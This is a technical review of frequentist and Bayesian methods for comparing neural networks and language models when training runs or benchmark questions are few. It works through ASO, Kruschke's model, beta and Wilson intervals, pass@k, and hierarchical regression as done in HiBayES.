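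With five runs, a researcher may not discover that some runs fail. If one run in 20 fails, there is a 77% chance that five runs include no failure. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly notes that after no successes in eight runs, an exact 95% interval for the success rate still reaches 37%. The study's 200 test questions do not narrow this interval, because they all test the same eight trained models.

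### A frequentist test for whole distributions

Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) present *deep-significance*, a software package for comparing neural networks with only a handful of training runs. They call Bayesian analysis an "attractive alternative" to significance tests, but object that it often requires MCMC and that users need experience checking convergence and defining suitable models and priors. Their package therefore offers frequentist tests, and they list "reliable and general Bayesian tests to evaluate experiments" as possible future work.

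The test they recommend for scores with an unusual or unknown distribution is Almost Stochastic Order (ASO), which Dror and colleagues had brought into language processing from statistics. It asks how far method A is from beating method B at every level of luck:

1. Sort each method's scores to get its quantile function. $F^{-1}(t)$ is the score that a share $t$ of A's runs do not exceed, so $F^{-1}(0.5)$ is A's median. $G^{-1}(t)$ is the same for B.
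2. Compute the violation ratio, the part of the squared distance between the two functions that comes from places where A is worse:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\int_{F^{-1}<G^{-1}} \left(F^{-1}(t)-G^{-1}(t)\right)^2 dt}{\int_0^1 \left(F^{-1}(t)-G^{-1}(t)\right)^2 dt}.$$

3. Draw new sets of scores from the observed ones, with replacement, and recompute the ratio. Repeat this many times and take the standard deviation $s$ of the results. This is the bootstrap.
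4. Compute an upper bound on the ratio, which at 95% confidence is $\varepsilon_{\min} = \varepsilon + 1.645\,s$.
5. Declare A better if $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is below a threshold $\tau$.

Suppose A scores 84, 91, 92, 93 and 94 in five runs, and B scores 86, 88, 89, 90 and 91. Rank by rank, A's lead is −2, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so the violation ratio is $4/40 = 0.1$. If A's worst run had scored 76 instead, the ratio would be $100/136 \approx 0.74$, which favours B even though A's mean would still be higher, at 89.2 against 88.8. Because the leads are squared, one failed run can outweigh four good ones. This is probably why ASO ranks Adam above RMSprop in the tagging example, with $\varepsilon = 0.016$, despite RMSprop's higher median. The Mann-Whitney U test, which uses only ranks, showed no significant difference ($p = 0.46$).

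The bootstrap bound matters a great deal with so few runs. If methods A and B are equally good and each has five runs, A will still lead at every rank in one experiment out of six, which gives a violation ratio of zero.

Dror and colleagues applied ASO to 510 comparisons of language-processing models and report that it gave a winner in all of them, while the U test gave one in 1%. They used a threshold of 0.5 and argued that one of the two models must win because the bound for A over B and the bound for B over A add up to one. But by the formula, the bounds add up to $1 + 3.29\,s$ at 95% confidence, so both can exceed 0.5. In an example from the deep-significance documentation, with five simulated runs per model, the two bounds for one pair are 0.93 and 1.0.

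### What the simulations found

Ulmer and colleagues measured the error rates of ASO and other tests on simulated scores. The table shows three of the tests, with a threshold of 0.2 for ASO and 0.05 for the p-values. The permutation test compares the observed difference with the differences that arise from shuffling scores between the methods. The misses for normal scores come from simulations in which the true difference between the methods is a third of a standard deviation. The two-peaked scores come from a mixture of two normal distributions.

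| Scores | Runs per method | ASO: false alarms | ASO: misses | t-test: false alarms | t-test: misses | Permutation: false alarms | Permutation: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 6.0% | 87.0% | 4.8% | 88.3% | 2.9% | 91.8% |
| Normal | 20 | 2.8% | 84.8% | 4.6% | 73.2% | 4.7% | 73.6% |
| Two-peaked | 5 | 0% | 99.4% | 0% | 99.9% | 2.8% | 89.2% |
| Two-peaked | 20 | 0% | 84.8% | 0.6% | 65.3% | 4.8% | 20.4% |

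With five runs, every test misses most of these differences. ASO hardly improves with 20 runs of normally distributed scores, and on the two-peaked scores it misses about four times as many differences as the permutation test. Ulmer and colleagues' own tables contradict their description of ASO as "statistically powerful". They acknowledge its higher miss rate and argue that avoiding false alarms matters more. They lowered the threshold for the same reason, since at 0.5 ASO raised a false alarm in 21.6% of the simulations with five normally distributed scores per method.

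An example in the documentation unintentionally shows how little five runs can establish. It simulates the same true advantage on three datasets, but the bounds are 0.006, 0.653 and 0.

### Five runs, then ten, on the cart-pole task

In a case study, Ulmer and colleagues used deep Q-learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, to balance a pole on a moving cart. The method keeps a second copy of the network as a stable target, and they compared updating that copy every 10 steps with every 20. After five runs of each, a power analysis suggested that they needed more data. Going to ten runs would reduce the uncertainty by a factor of 1.41, and 15 by a factor of 1.73, so they settled on ten. ASO then gave a bound of 0.02 and a bootstrap test gave $p = 0.005$, both in favour of updating every 10 steps.

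Another table in the same study is inconsistent with this result. It adds a third configuration and shows a bound of 1.0 in both directions for the original two, so neither beats the other. The table's correction for multiple comparisons could have raised 0.02 only to about 0.03. Either the table uses different scores or one of the figures is wrong.

### Kruschke's model for two groups

The psychologist John Kruschke proposed a Bayesian replacement for the two-sample t-test in 2013. It treats score $i$ of method $j$ as a draw from a Student distribution:

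$$y_{ij} \sim t(\mu_j, \sigma_j, \nu), \qquad \mu_j \sim N(M, S), \qquad \sigma_j \sim U(L, H), \qquad \nu - 1 \sim Exponential(\text{mean } 29).$$

Each method has its own centre $\mu_j$ and spread $\sigma_j$, and both share the tail parameter $\nu$. The analyst chooses $M$, $S$, $L$ and $H$ to make the priors broad. Separate spreads suit neural networks because some training methods are much less stable than others. In *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), the typical error of a single-run score reached 77% for one method on a dataset with 20 training examples, while another method stayed far more stable across training sizes.

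*Bayesian Estimation Supersedes the t-Test* (Meredith and Kruschke, 2021) demonstrates the model on invented reaction times with six values per group, about as many as a typical deep-learning comparison has. The posterior mean of the difference is 1.44, the 95% credible interval runs from 0.27 to 2.60, and the probability that the difference is positive is 0.988. Welch's t-test on the same data gives a narrower interval, from 0.60 to 2.37, and a two-sided p-value of 0.004. The Bayesian analysis is more cautious here, mainly because its broad priors allow for more noise than the samples show. The posterior means of the two groups' spreads are 1.00 and 0.83, while the sample standard deviations are 0.75 and 0.61.

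Twelve values provide almost no information about the tails. The 95% interval for $\nu$ runs from 0.8 to 97, which covers everything from extremely heavy tails to a practically normal curve. Five training runs per method would provide even less information, so the prior determines how strongly the model discounts an odd run.

The prior on the spread matters too. If we assume normal scores and a flat prior on the mean, we can work out the posterior by hand. The table gives the half-width of the 95% interval for the mean of $n$ values, in units of their standard deviation. The values could be the differences between two methods trained with the same seeds.

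| Values | Prior flat in $\log\sigma$ (same as the t-test) | Prior flat in $\sigma$ | $\sigma$ known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 10.4 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.64 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The two flat priors nearly agree at ten values, differ by a third at five, and disagree too much at three to be useful together. In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) trained a news classifier with three seeds, with and without two changes to the training method. The published mean gain of 1.03 points and its interval imply individual gains of about 0.76, 1.13 and 1.20 points. The probability that the changes help is 0.99 with the first prior and 0.94 with the second. Only the first result meets the 0.95 rule, so the verdict depends on the choice of prior, which few researchers would think to justify.

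### The same shortage in frequentist tests

Du's rule requires a bootstrap interval above zero and a p-value below 0.05 from a test that randomly flips the signs of the gains. Three gains have only eight possible sign patterns, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.25, and no improvement, however large, can pass. Du presents this as a deliberate guardrail. It does prevent false claims, but with three gains the result is known before any training. With five paired seeds, the lowest possible p-value of the signed-rank test is 0.0625, which is why *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) does not claim significance for its five-seed experiment.

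More runs solve the problem when researchers have the resources for them. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a U test on five seeds found no significant difference in one environment, but with 15 seeds the new method beat every baseline at $p < 0.002$. A simulation based on the first five seeds estimated the power to detect a 1.5-fold difference at 0.33 with five seeds, 0.69 with ten and 0.84 with 15.

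Showing that two methods are equivalent can take even more runs. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two training methods, with two runs each, in which average AUC on a detection task differed by less than 0.006. With a margin of 0.01, two runs per method had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. An 80% chance would require 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal. A Bayesian test with flat priors and the 0.95 rule would need at least as many, because it is stricter than the frequentist equivalence test. Knopov and Shvai point out that the Bayesian approach with a ROPE has no formula for the number of runs. However, an analyst can estimate the number by simulation, and Kruschke's software has functions for this.

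### Six taggers and two corpora

Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, brought the hierarchical correlated t-test to language processing. They compared six part-of-speech taggers, from the simple TnT to the neural tagger Flair, on two collections of *Wall Street Journal* text, the Penn Treebank and OntoNotes. Twenty rounds of ten-fold cross-validation gave 200 scores per tagger on each collection. They used the baycomp package and drew 50,000 posterior samples for each comparison. The ROPE was about 0.2 percentage points for word accuracy and 2 to 3 points for accuracy on whole sentences and on words absent from the training data.

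| Word accuracy | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT against Flair | 0.158 | 0.000 | 0.842 |
| Collins against LAPOS | 0.116 | 0.617 | 0.267 |
| LAPOS against Stanford | 0.099 | 0.822 | 0.079 |
| NLP4J against Flair | 0.150 | 0.055 | 0.795 |

Szymański and Gorman used the most probable outcome for each pair to rank Flair first, NLP4J second and TnT last, with the other three practically equivalent. An earlier study by Gorman and Steven Bedrick had found the Stanford tagger significantly better than LAPOS on the standard division of the Penn Treebank into training and test data, but on only one of 20 random divisions. The high probability that these two taggers are equivalent fits the result from the random divisions. The new analysis also helps show where the improvements are. Flair is probably better than NLP4J on words overall, but the two are most likely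 equivalent on unfamiliar words, with a probability of 0.62.

None of the 45 comparisons (15 pairs on three measures) reached a probability of 0.95, and the highest was 0.906. The model predicts results on a new corpus, so the study has a sample size of two, however many times the taggers are retrained on each corpus. With only two datasets, the prior largely determines the estimate of how much the true difference varies between corpora, which is probably why even TnT has a 16% chance against Flair. The two corpora are also so similar that they hardly represent English text in general, and Szymański and Gorman say their estimates are valid only if the datasets are representative. They also advise against their own choice of ROPE, which they had matched to earlier confidence intervals, and recommend basing it on disagreement between human annotators or on the needs of a later task.

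The study varied how the data was divided, so it does not isolate the effect of the seed. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) describes a hierarchical model closer to the five-run problem. The model gives each method its own mean and variance over repeated draws of the training data. It also includes a shared term for each draw, since a lucky draw can help all methods at once. It then gives the posterior probability that one method's true score is better than another's.

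### How much of the objection holds

The weakest part of the objection by Ulmer and colleagues is that Bayesian tests need MCMC. With normal scores and flat priors, the posterior for paired runs has a formula. For unpaired runs, a program can draw each method's mean from its own Student distribution and subtract, with no Markov chain. Kruschke's model does need a chain, but it has only five unknowns. In the reaction-time example, the software printed R-hat values of at most 1.003 and effective sample sizes above 14,000 by default. The bootstrap also takes computing time. According to the deep-significance documentation, one ASO test on two sets of 1,000 scores takes about two minutes on a single process, not much less than the three minutes for the hierarchical classifier test.

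Checking convergence takes some training, but diagnostics exist for it. The bootstrap has no diagnostic to show that a sample is too small. If all of A's runs beat all of B's, the same is true of every resample, so $s$ and ASO's bound are both zero, which is ASO's most confident result. With three runs each, this happens by chance in one out of 20 comparisons of equally good methods. In the simulations by Ulmer and colleagues, an ordinary bootstrap test on five normal scores per method had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% instead of the intended 5%. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) takes care to present its bootstrap intervals over four seeds only as a description of those runs.

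Choosing the model is a more serious difficulty, and better software will not remove it. Kruschke's Student distribution has one peak and treats failed runs as outliers, so with enough data its centre would follow the successful runs. On the tagging scores it would probably favour RMSprop, while ASO favours Adam. An analyst who cares about failures could model the chance of failure separately from the scores of successful runs, but would have to write that model, choose its priors and accept that five runs provide little information about rare failures. ASO avoids this work because squaring the distances already determines how much a failure counts, though the user still has to choose a threshold.

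When runs are scarce, the prior is also the most useful part of a Bayesian analysis. A laboratory that has trained hundreds of similar models knows roughly how much the score varies between seeds, and a prior can include that knowledge, which the usual t-test does not use. If the spread is known, five paired runs give an interval as narrow as the t-test would give with seven or eight.

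## Small language-model benchmarks: posteriors with a formula

Comparing finished language models requires no training, so the usual limit is the number of questions. Suppose two models take a mathematics contest of 30 questions, each marked right or wrong. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has that many each year, in two papers of 15. Many other benchmarks are small because experts have to write and check every question. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives examples: MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, LiveBench averages 55 questions per task, and some categories of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath have fewer than three problems.

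### An interval with no width

The usual error bar for an accuracy relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results follows an approximately normal distribution. If a model answers $k$ of $N$ questions correctly and $\hat\theta = k/N$, the 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{N}}.$$

For 28 correct answers out of 30, this interval runs from 84.4% to an impossible 102.3%. For 30 out of 30, the square root is zero, so the interval has no width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never makes a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults when they applied the formula to real results from a 20-question test of tool use and one of the 2025 AIME exams.

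A Bayesian can give the true accuracy $\theta$ a uniform prior. The likelihood is proportional to $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k}$, so the posterior is a beta distribution:

$$\theta \mid k \sim Beta(1+k,\; 1+N-k).$$

After a perfect score on 30 questions, the posterior probability that the accuracy is below $x$ is $x^{31}$. The 95% credible interval therefore runs from $0.025^{1/31} = 88.8\%$ to $0.975^{1/31} = 99.9\%$.

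There is also a frequentist fix, the Wilson interval of 1927. It contains every accuracy $\theta$ within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error, $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/N}$, is computed from $\theta$ rather than from the score.

| Correct out of 30 | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Credible interval, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.0% to 96.7% | 66.4% to 92.7% | 66.3% to 92.5% |
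| 28 | 84.4% to 102.3% | 78.7% to 98.2% | 78.6% to 98.0% |
| 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

The last two columns are nearly the same. Wilson's interval also uses the normal approximation, so the problem with the usual interval comes more from estimating the standard error with the observed score than from the central limit theorem.

### Two models, 28 against 25

Suppose model A gets 28 questions right and model B gets 25. If we treat the scores as independent, the posteriors are Beta(29, 3) and Beta(26, 6), and the probability that A is the more accurate model has an exact formula. With $B(\cdot,\cdot)$ for the beta function,

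$$P(\theta_A > \theta_B) = \sum_{i=0}^{5} \binom{25+i}{i}\frac{B(3+i,\,55)}{B(3,\,29)}.$$

The six terms are 0.154, 0.207, 0.189, 0.147, 0.105 and 0.071, and sum to 0.872. To avoid the algebra, one can draw a few thousand pairs of accuracies from the two posteriors and count how often A's is higher.

The two models answered the same questions and both tend to get the hard ones wrong, so it isn't reasonable to treat their results as independent. The totals allow only three tables of results, in which B shares none, one or both of A's two errors.

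A simple paired model puts a Dirichlet prior on the probabilities of a question's four possible outcomes (both right, only A right, only B right, both wrong). A's accuracy minus B's equals the probability that only A is right minus the probability that only B is right, so questions on which the models agree do not affect which model is judged better. If only A is right on $T$ questions and only B on $U$, a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1) prior gives A's share of the disagreements a Beta($1+T$, $1+U$) posterior. A is better if that share exceeds one half.

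| Only A right | Only B right | Both right | Both wrong | P(A better), Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1) | P(A better), Dirichlet(½, ½, ½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 25 | 2 | 0.938 | 0.967 |
| 4 | 1 | 24 | 1 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| 5 | 2 | 23 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.872 |

Pairing strengthens the case for A when B also fails the questions that A fails. But three to seven disagreements are very little evidence, so the choice of prior visibly affects the result. In the top row, the posterior probability exceeds the 0.95 threshold under the second prior, which gives each model's accuracy a uniform distribution, but not under the first.

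Under the first prior, the probability that A is the worse model exactly equals a frequentist quantity, the one-sided mid-p value of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. With three wins and no losses, both values are half of 1/8, or 0.0625.

Bowyer and colleagues use a different paired model, which has no formula. Each model has a hidden score on each question and answers correctly if the score is positive, and the two hidden scores have a correlation $\rho$. The accuracies have uniform priors, and the prior on $\rho$ puts 81% of its probability on positive values. They fit the model by importance sampling:

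1. Draw 10,000 sets of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior.
2. For each set, compute the probabilities of the four outcomes.
3. Weight the set by the probability it gives to the observed table.
4. Resample the sets in proportion to their weights, and read the difference in accuracy from the result.

The method needs no Markov chain, and the slowest of their Bayesian calculations took 200 milliseconds.

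### The case against the central limit theorem

To test the intervals, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 tests for each, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They measured how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Both that interval and the bootstrap did worse on shorter tests, while the Wilson and credible intervals stayed close to their stated level at every size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or credible intervals for a single model, and Bayesian intervals for most other cases. They accept that the usual interval works on benchmarks with thousands of questions, but decline to name an exact size at which it becomes safe.

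The 92.5% figure is an average over models of very different accuracy. If true accuracies are spread evenly from 0 to 1, all 101 possible scores on a 100-question test are equally likely, so 2 tests in 101 end with every answer right or every answer wrong. In those tests the usual interval has zero width and always misses the true accuracy, which accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall. At 100 questions, the usual interval is nearly as good as it should be for a model that gets 60% of them right, but much worse than the average suggests for a model close to full marks.

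The simulation also favours the credible interval because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. Averaged over that distribution, a 95% credible interval always has 95% coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with accuracies concentrated near 17%, 50% or 83%. The credible intervals were then too wide on short tests, a fairly harmless error. Credible intervals can also miss the true accuracy too often. A model with a true accuracy of 98% makes two or more mistakes on 30 questions 12% of the time, and the credible interval for 28 out of 30 stops just short of 98%. Coverage at that accuracy is therefore 88%, compared with 98% for the Wilson interval. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), a review, says credible intervals have good coverage provided their priors are appropriate.

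The Bayesian method has a clearer advantage for scores that are not simple averages, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. An analyst can draw the probabilities of true and false positives and negatives from a Dirichlet posterior, compute F1 for each draw and take percentiles to get an interval. In the simulations, these intervals had the right coverage, while the bootstrap intervals were too narrow. A frequentist interval for the ratio of two models' odds of success, based on Fisher's exact test, was infinitely wide in 6.5% of the simulations with 30 questions.

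### Several answers per question

Language models usually pick words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes repeated attempts. Pass@$k$ is a common measure of the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

Their model allows grades as well as right and wrong. Suppose a model answers $M$ questions $N$ times each, and grade $g$ is worth $w_g$ points. Each question has its own unknown probabilities for the grades, with a uniform Dirichlet prior. Let $\nu_{qg}$ be one plus the number of attempts at question $q$ that received grade $g$, and let $T$ be $N$ plus the number of grades. The expected score on question $q$ is $m_q = \sum_g w_g \nu_{qg}/T$, and the posterior mean and variance for the whole test are

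$$\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{q} m_q, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M^2(T+1)}\sum_{q}\left(\sum_g \frac{w_g^2\,\nu_{qg}}{T} - m_q^2\right).$$

A question with five correct answers (1 point each), two half-correct ones (½ point each) and one wrong one (0 points) has a plain average of 0.75. The posterior mean is $(6 + 1.5)/11 = 0.68$, with a standard deviation of 0.11. With many questions, the total score is approximately normal, so the 95% interval is $\mu \pm 1.96\sigma$.

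Hariri and colleagues give every question its own independent uniform prior. With 30 questions, these priors imply a 95% probability that average accuracy lies between about 40% and 60%, and one answer per question is too little data to outweigh them. A model that answers all 30 questions correctly in a single run gets a posterior mean of 2/3 and an interval from 58% to 75%, whereas the beta posterior's interval for the same result starts at 88.8%. After 80 perfect runs the posterior mean is 98.8%, so the priors matter much less, but the formula is a poor choice for a single run.

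Hariri and colleagues ran 20 models 80 times on each of four contests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 (from Harvard and MIT), and BrUMO 2025 (from Brown University). This produced 192,000 answers and took 7,445 GPU-hours. For 11 of the models, they measured how many runs it took for the ranking to settle into its final order. On HMMT, the average was 44 runs with the posterior mean and about 70 with the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO, the averages were 27 and 49. On AIME 2025, the ranking often failed to settle within 80 runs.

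These results support using average accuracy instead of pass@k, but they provide little evidence about Bayesian methods. For $N$ right-or-wrong answers with average accuracy $a$, the posterior mean is $(1 + Na)/(N+2)$, so it always ranks models in the same order as the plain average, as Hariri and colleagues prove. The final order was also the ranking by average accuracy, which puts pass@k at a disadvantage because pass@k measures something else.

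An informative prior can change the ranking. In a simulation with eight models, Hariri and colleagues used results from an older version of each model as the prior for the new one. A few old runs improved the ranking when new runs were scarce, but sixteen old runs made it worse once there were more new runs, because they kept the estimates too close to the older versions' results.

### Intervals that overlap

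The abstract of *Don't Pass@k* recommends declaring a difference only when the two credible intervals do not overlap. With 95% intervals, this rule is much stricter than requiring a 0.95 probability that the higher-scoring model is better. If two scores have the same posterior standard deviation $\sigma$, their 95% intervals separate when the gap exceeds $3.92\sigma$. The standard deviation of the difference is $1.41\sigma$, so the gap is then 2.77 standard deviations from zero, and the probability that the higher-scoring model is better is 0.997. A 0.95 threshold requires a gap of only $2.33\sigma$.

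Suppose one model gives 30 correct answers and another gives 25. If the scores are independent, the probability that the first model is better is 0.988. The overlap rule would still leave the comparison undecided, because the credible intervals, 88.8% to 99.9% and 66.3% to 92.5%, overlap.

In their own rankings, Hariri and colleagues drop the overlap rule and require the gap to be at least 1.645 standard deviations, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. For two simulated models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions, they needed about 199 runs of each model to reach this threshold, whereas the overlap rule would need about 570. Because the rankings compare only neighbouring models, a chain of small gaps can give two clearly different models the same rank.

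All these probabilities apply only to the 30 questions in the contest. With 80 runs of each question, $\sigma$ is at most one percentage point. More runs would shrink it towards zero but would not show how the models would do on next year's questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its high reasoning setting ranked above OpenThinker2-32B on AIME 2025 and below it on BrUMO, and the 1.645 rule classified both gaps as real differences. Judging which model is better at contest mathematics requires treating the questions as a sample too, as the beta posterior does.

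### The evalstats simulations

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) is the most extensive test of these intervals. It introduces evalstats, a Python package that automatically chooses a method based on the type of score and the number of questions. Arawjo keeps to frequentist terms and calls every interval a confidence interval, but acknowledges that some are technically credible intervals.

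For right-or-wrong questions, Arawjo simulated models at 12 true accuracies between 2% and 98%. The Jeffreys interval is the credible interval under a Beta(½, ½) prior. The table's last column gives the lowest coverage in any single setting.

| 95% interval | 15 questions | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual normal | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
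| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 95.4% | 95.1% | 89.0% |

Many of the simulated accuracies were extreme, and the first two methods do poorly there. At a true accuracy of 98%, 74% of 15-question tests give a perfect score and therefore an interval of zero width. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results instead, the usual interval had 84.9% coverage at 15 questions and 94.9% at 100. On that evidence, Bowyer and colleagues' warning about tests with fewer than a few hundred questions is somewhat too broad for a single model's accuracy. The Wilson interval takes one line of code, so there is little reason to work out exactly how many questions make the usual interval acceptable.

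The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals performed about equally well, and Arawjo chose Wilson because it is frequentist. For differences between paired ratings on a five-point scale, the package uses a Bayesian interval with a conjugate prior because it was narrower than the alternatives.

For paired right-or-wrong answers, Bowyer and colleagues found their Bayesian model far better than the frequentist methods they tried, which were only the usual normal interval and the bootstrap. Arawjo also tested the Bonett-Price interval, which had better worst-case coverage and fewer false alarms than the Bayesian model, and ran much faster. The Bayesian method also got worse beyond about 125 questions, probably because of the importance sampling rather than the model itself. With that many questions, the posterior fills only a small part of the prior's range, and by a rough calculation for accuracies near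 50%, the 10,000 draws are equivalent to at most about 250 independent ones. More draws or a better distribution to draw from would fix this.

The Bonett-Price interval looks rather Bayesian because it adds one invented win for each model to the disagreements before applying a normal formula. With three real wins for A and none for B, the interval for A's lead runs from −3.9 to 22.7 percentage points.

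The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions. Arawjo describes this cutoff as only loosely based on the simulations, where controlling false alarms without losing power was hardest at 15 questions. The package also requires at least 15 human ratings to correct scores from language-model judges, partly because other researchers had found that this correction works badly with very few ratings. A beta posterior has no such minimum. Five correct answers out of five give an interval from 54% to 99.6%, which is legitimate but too wide for most decisions and heavily dependent on the prior.

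### When the questions are not independent

Every formula so far assumes the marks are correct, so a posterior computed from a biased judge's marks will precisely estimate the wrong quantity. Agreement with human raters is not enough to prevent this. Arawjo found in simulated five-point ratings that, for several common measures of agreement, the risk of a false alarm was highest when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9, which researchers usually call almost perfect. The package therefore uses the human-rated answers to estimate the judge's bias and corrects the scores and intervals for it.

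The formulas for a single accuracy also assume independent questions. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Bowyer and colleagues give each passage $t$ its own accuracy,

$$\theta_t \sim Beta\big(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the overall accuracy and a small $d$ means that passages differ a lot. Two questions on the same passage then have a correlation of $1/(d+1)$. With $d = 1$ and six passages of five questions, the variance of the average score is $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$ times what it would be for independent questions, so the 30 questions are worth only ten. In simulations, the Bayesian version of this model was the only method with the right coverage at all sizes. The standard frequentist correction for clusters gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests.

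Repeated attempts create the same problem. An analyst who enters 80 attempts at each of 30 questions into the beta formula as 2,400 independent results will get a very narrow posterior. If attempts at the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,400 attempts give about as much information as 59 independent results for predicting the score on new questions.

The model for passages has only two unknowns once each passage's accuracy has been integrated out, so importance sampling can handle it. A study that also varies the prompt, language and task type needs an effect for each and an estimate of how much each effect varies. Importance sampling from the prior becomes useless with dozens of unknowns, so analysts generally fit a hierarchical regression using Markov chains.

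## Language-model evaluations with nested data: hierarchical regression

Most evaluations of language models produce nested data. A model answers each question several times, the questions belong to tasks or subdomains within domains such as coding, and several models answer all the questions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe a similar hierarchy of scenarios, instances and samples for agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools). They separate the noise in repeated attempts from real differences between tasks. An analyst who mixes the two can easily report an interval that is several times too narrow.

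### Two hundred attempts at twenty tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks ten times each. It solves 11 of them every time, seven never, and two on half of its attempts, so 120 of the 200 attempts succeed. The usual formula for independent results gives a success rate of 60% ± 6.8 percentage points. But with $M$ tasks and $R$ attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{MR},$$

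where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance of single attempts at the same task. More attempts reduce only the second term.

The variance of the 20 task averages, 0.226, includes both terms. It gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.226/20} = 0.106$ and an interval of ±21 points, three times as wide as the first one. One attempt at each task would have given about ±22 points, so the other 180 attempts barely improved the estimate of how the agent would do on new tasks.

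If we only want to know how the agent does on these 20 tasks, the first term drops out. Only two tasks had mixed results, so the interval shrinks to ±2.2 points. The ±6.8-point interval is therefore not the right one for either question.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name these two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

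The interval of ±21 points is a simple case of clustered standard errors, which treat each task as one unit. This correction widens the interval without changing the estimate, and sometimes it makes little difference. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranked four language models by the quality of their research ideas, using 1,200 paired comparisons in 200 groups, with one literature context per group. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, and the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

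A hierarchical regression also accounts for the nesting, but its partial pooling changes the estimates too. It can also handle several levels at once.

### A regression on the logit scale

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software package for such regressions, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The work was motivated partly by cost, since a single agent task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computing and evaluators may have fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

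A regression adds up effects, for example of the model, the domain and the task. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so HiBayES adds the effects on the logit scale:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An accuracy of 50% is 0 on this scale, and one logit more is 73%. From 90%, one logit more is only 96%. The simplest example in the paper estimates one language model's accuracy in two domains. If the model answers $k_j$ of $n_j$ questions correctly in domain $j$, then

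$$k_j \sim Binomial(n_j, p_j), \qquad \text{logit}(p_j) = d_j, \qquad d_j \sim N(\mu, \sigma_d),$$

$$\mu = \mu_0 + \sigma_0 z, \qquad \mu_0 \sim N(0,1), \qquad z \sim N(0,1), \qquad \sigma_0 \sim HalfNormal(0.5), \qquad \sigma_d \sim HalfNormal(0.1).$$

A HalfNormal distribution is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. The parameter $\sigma_d$ controls how much the domains differ, and therefore how strongly the model pools them.

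For several language models, HiBayES stacks the levels. Language model $i$ has an overall ability, its ability in domain $j$ varies around that, and its ability in subdomain $k$ varies around the domain's:

$$a_i = \mu_0 + \sigma_M z_i, \qquad a_{ij} = a_i + \sigma_D z_{ij}, \qquad a_{ijk} = a_{ij} + \sigma_S z_{ijk}.$$

Each $z$ has a standard normal prior, and each of the three spreads has a HalfNormal(0.1) prior.

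The package draws from the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler. By default it runs four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up iterations and 2,000 to 4,000 retained draws. It then prints a summary table and trace plots, which the analyst uses to check R-hat, divergences and the effective sample size. Luettgau and colleagues recommend an effective sample size at least as large as the number of draws in one chain, a much stricter minimum than the 400 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend. They also advise running prior predictive checks before fitting the model.

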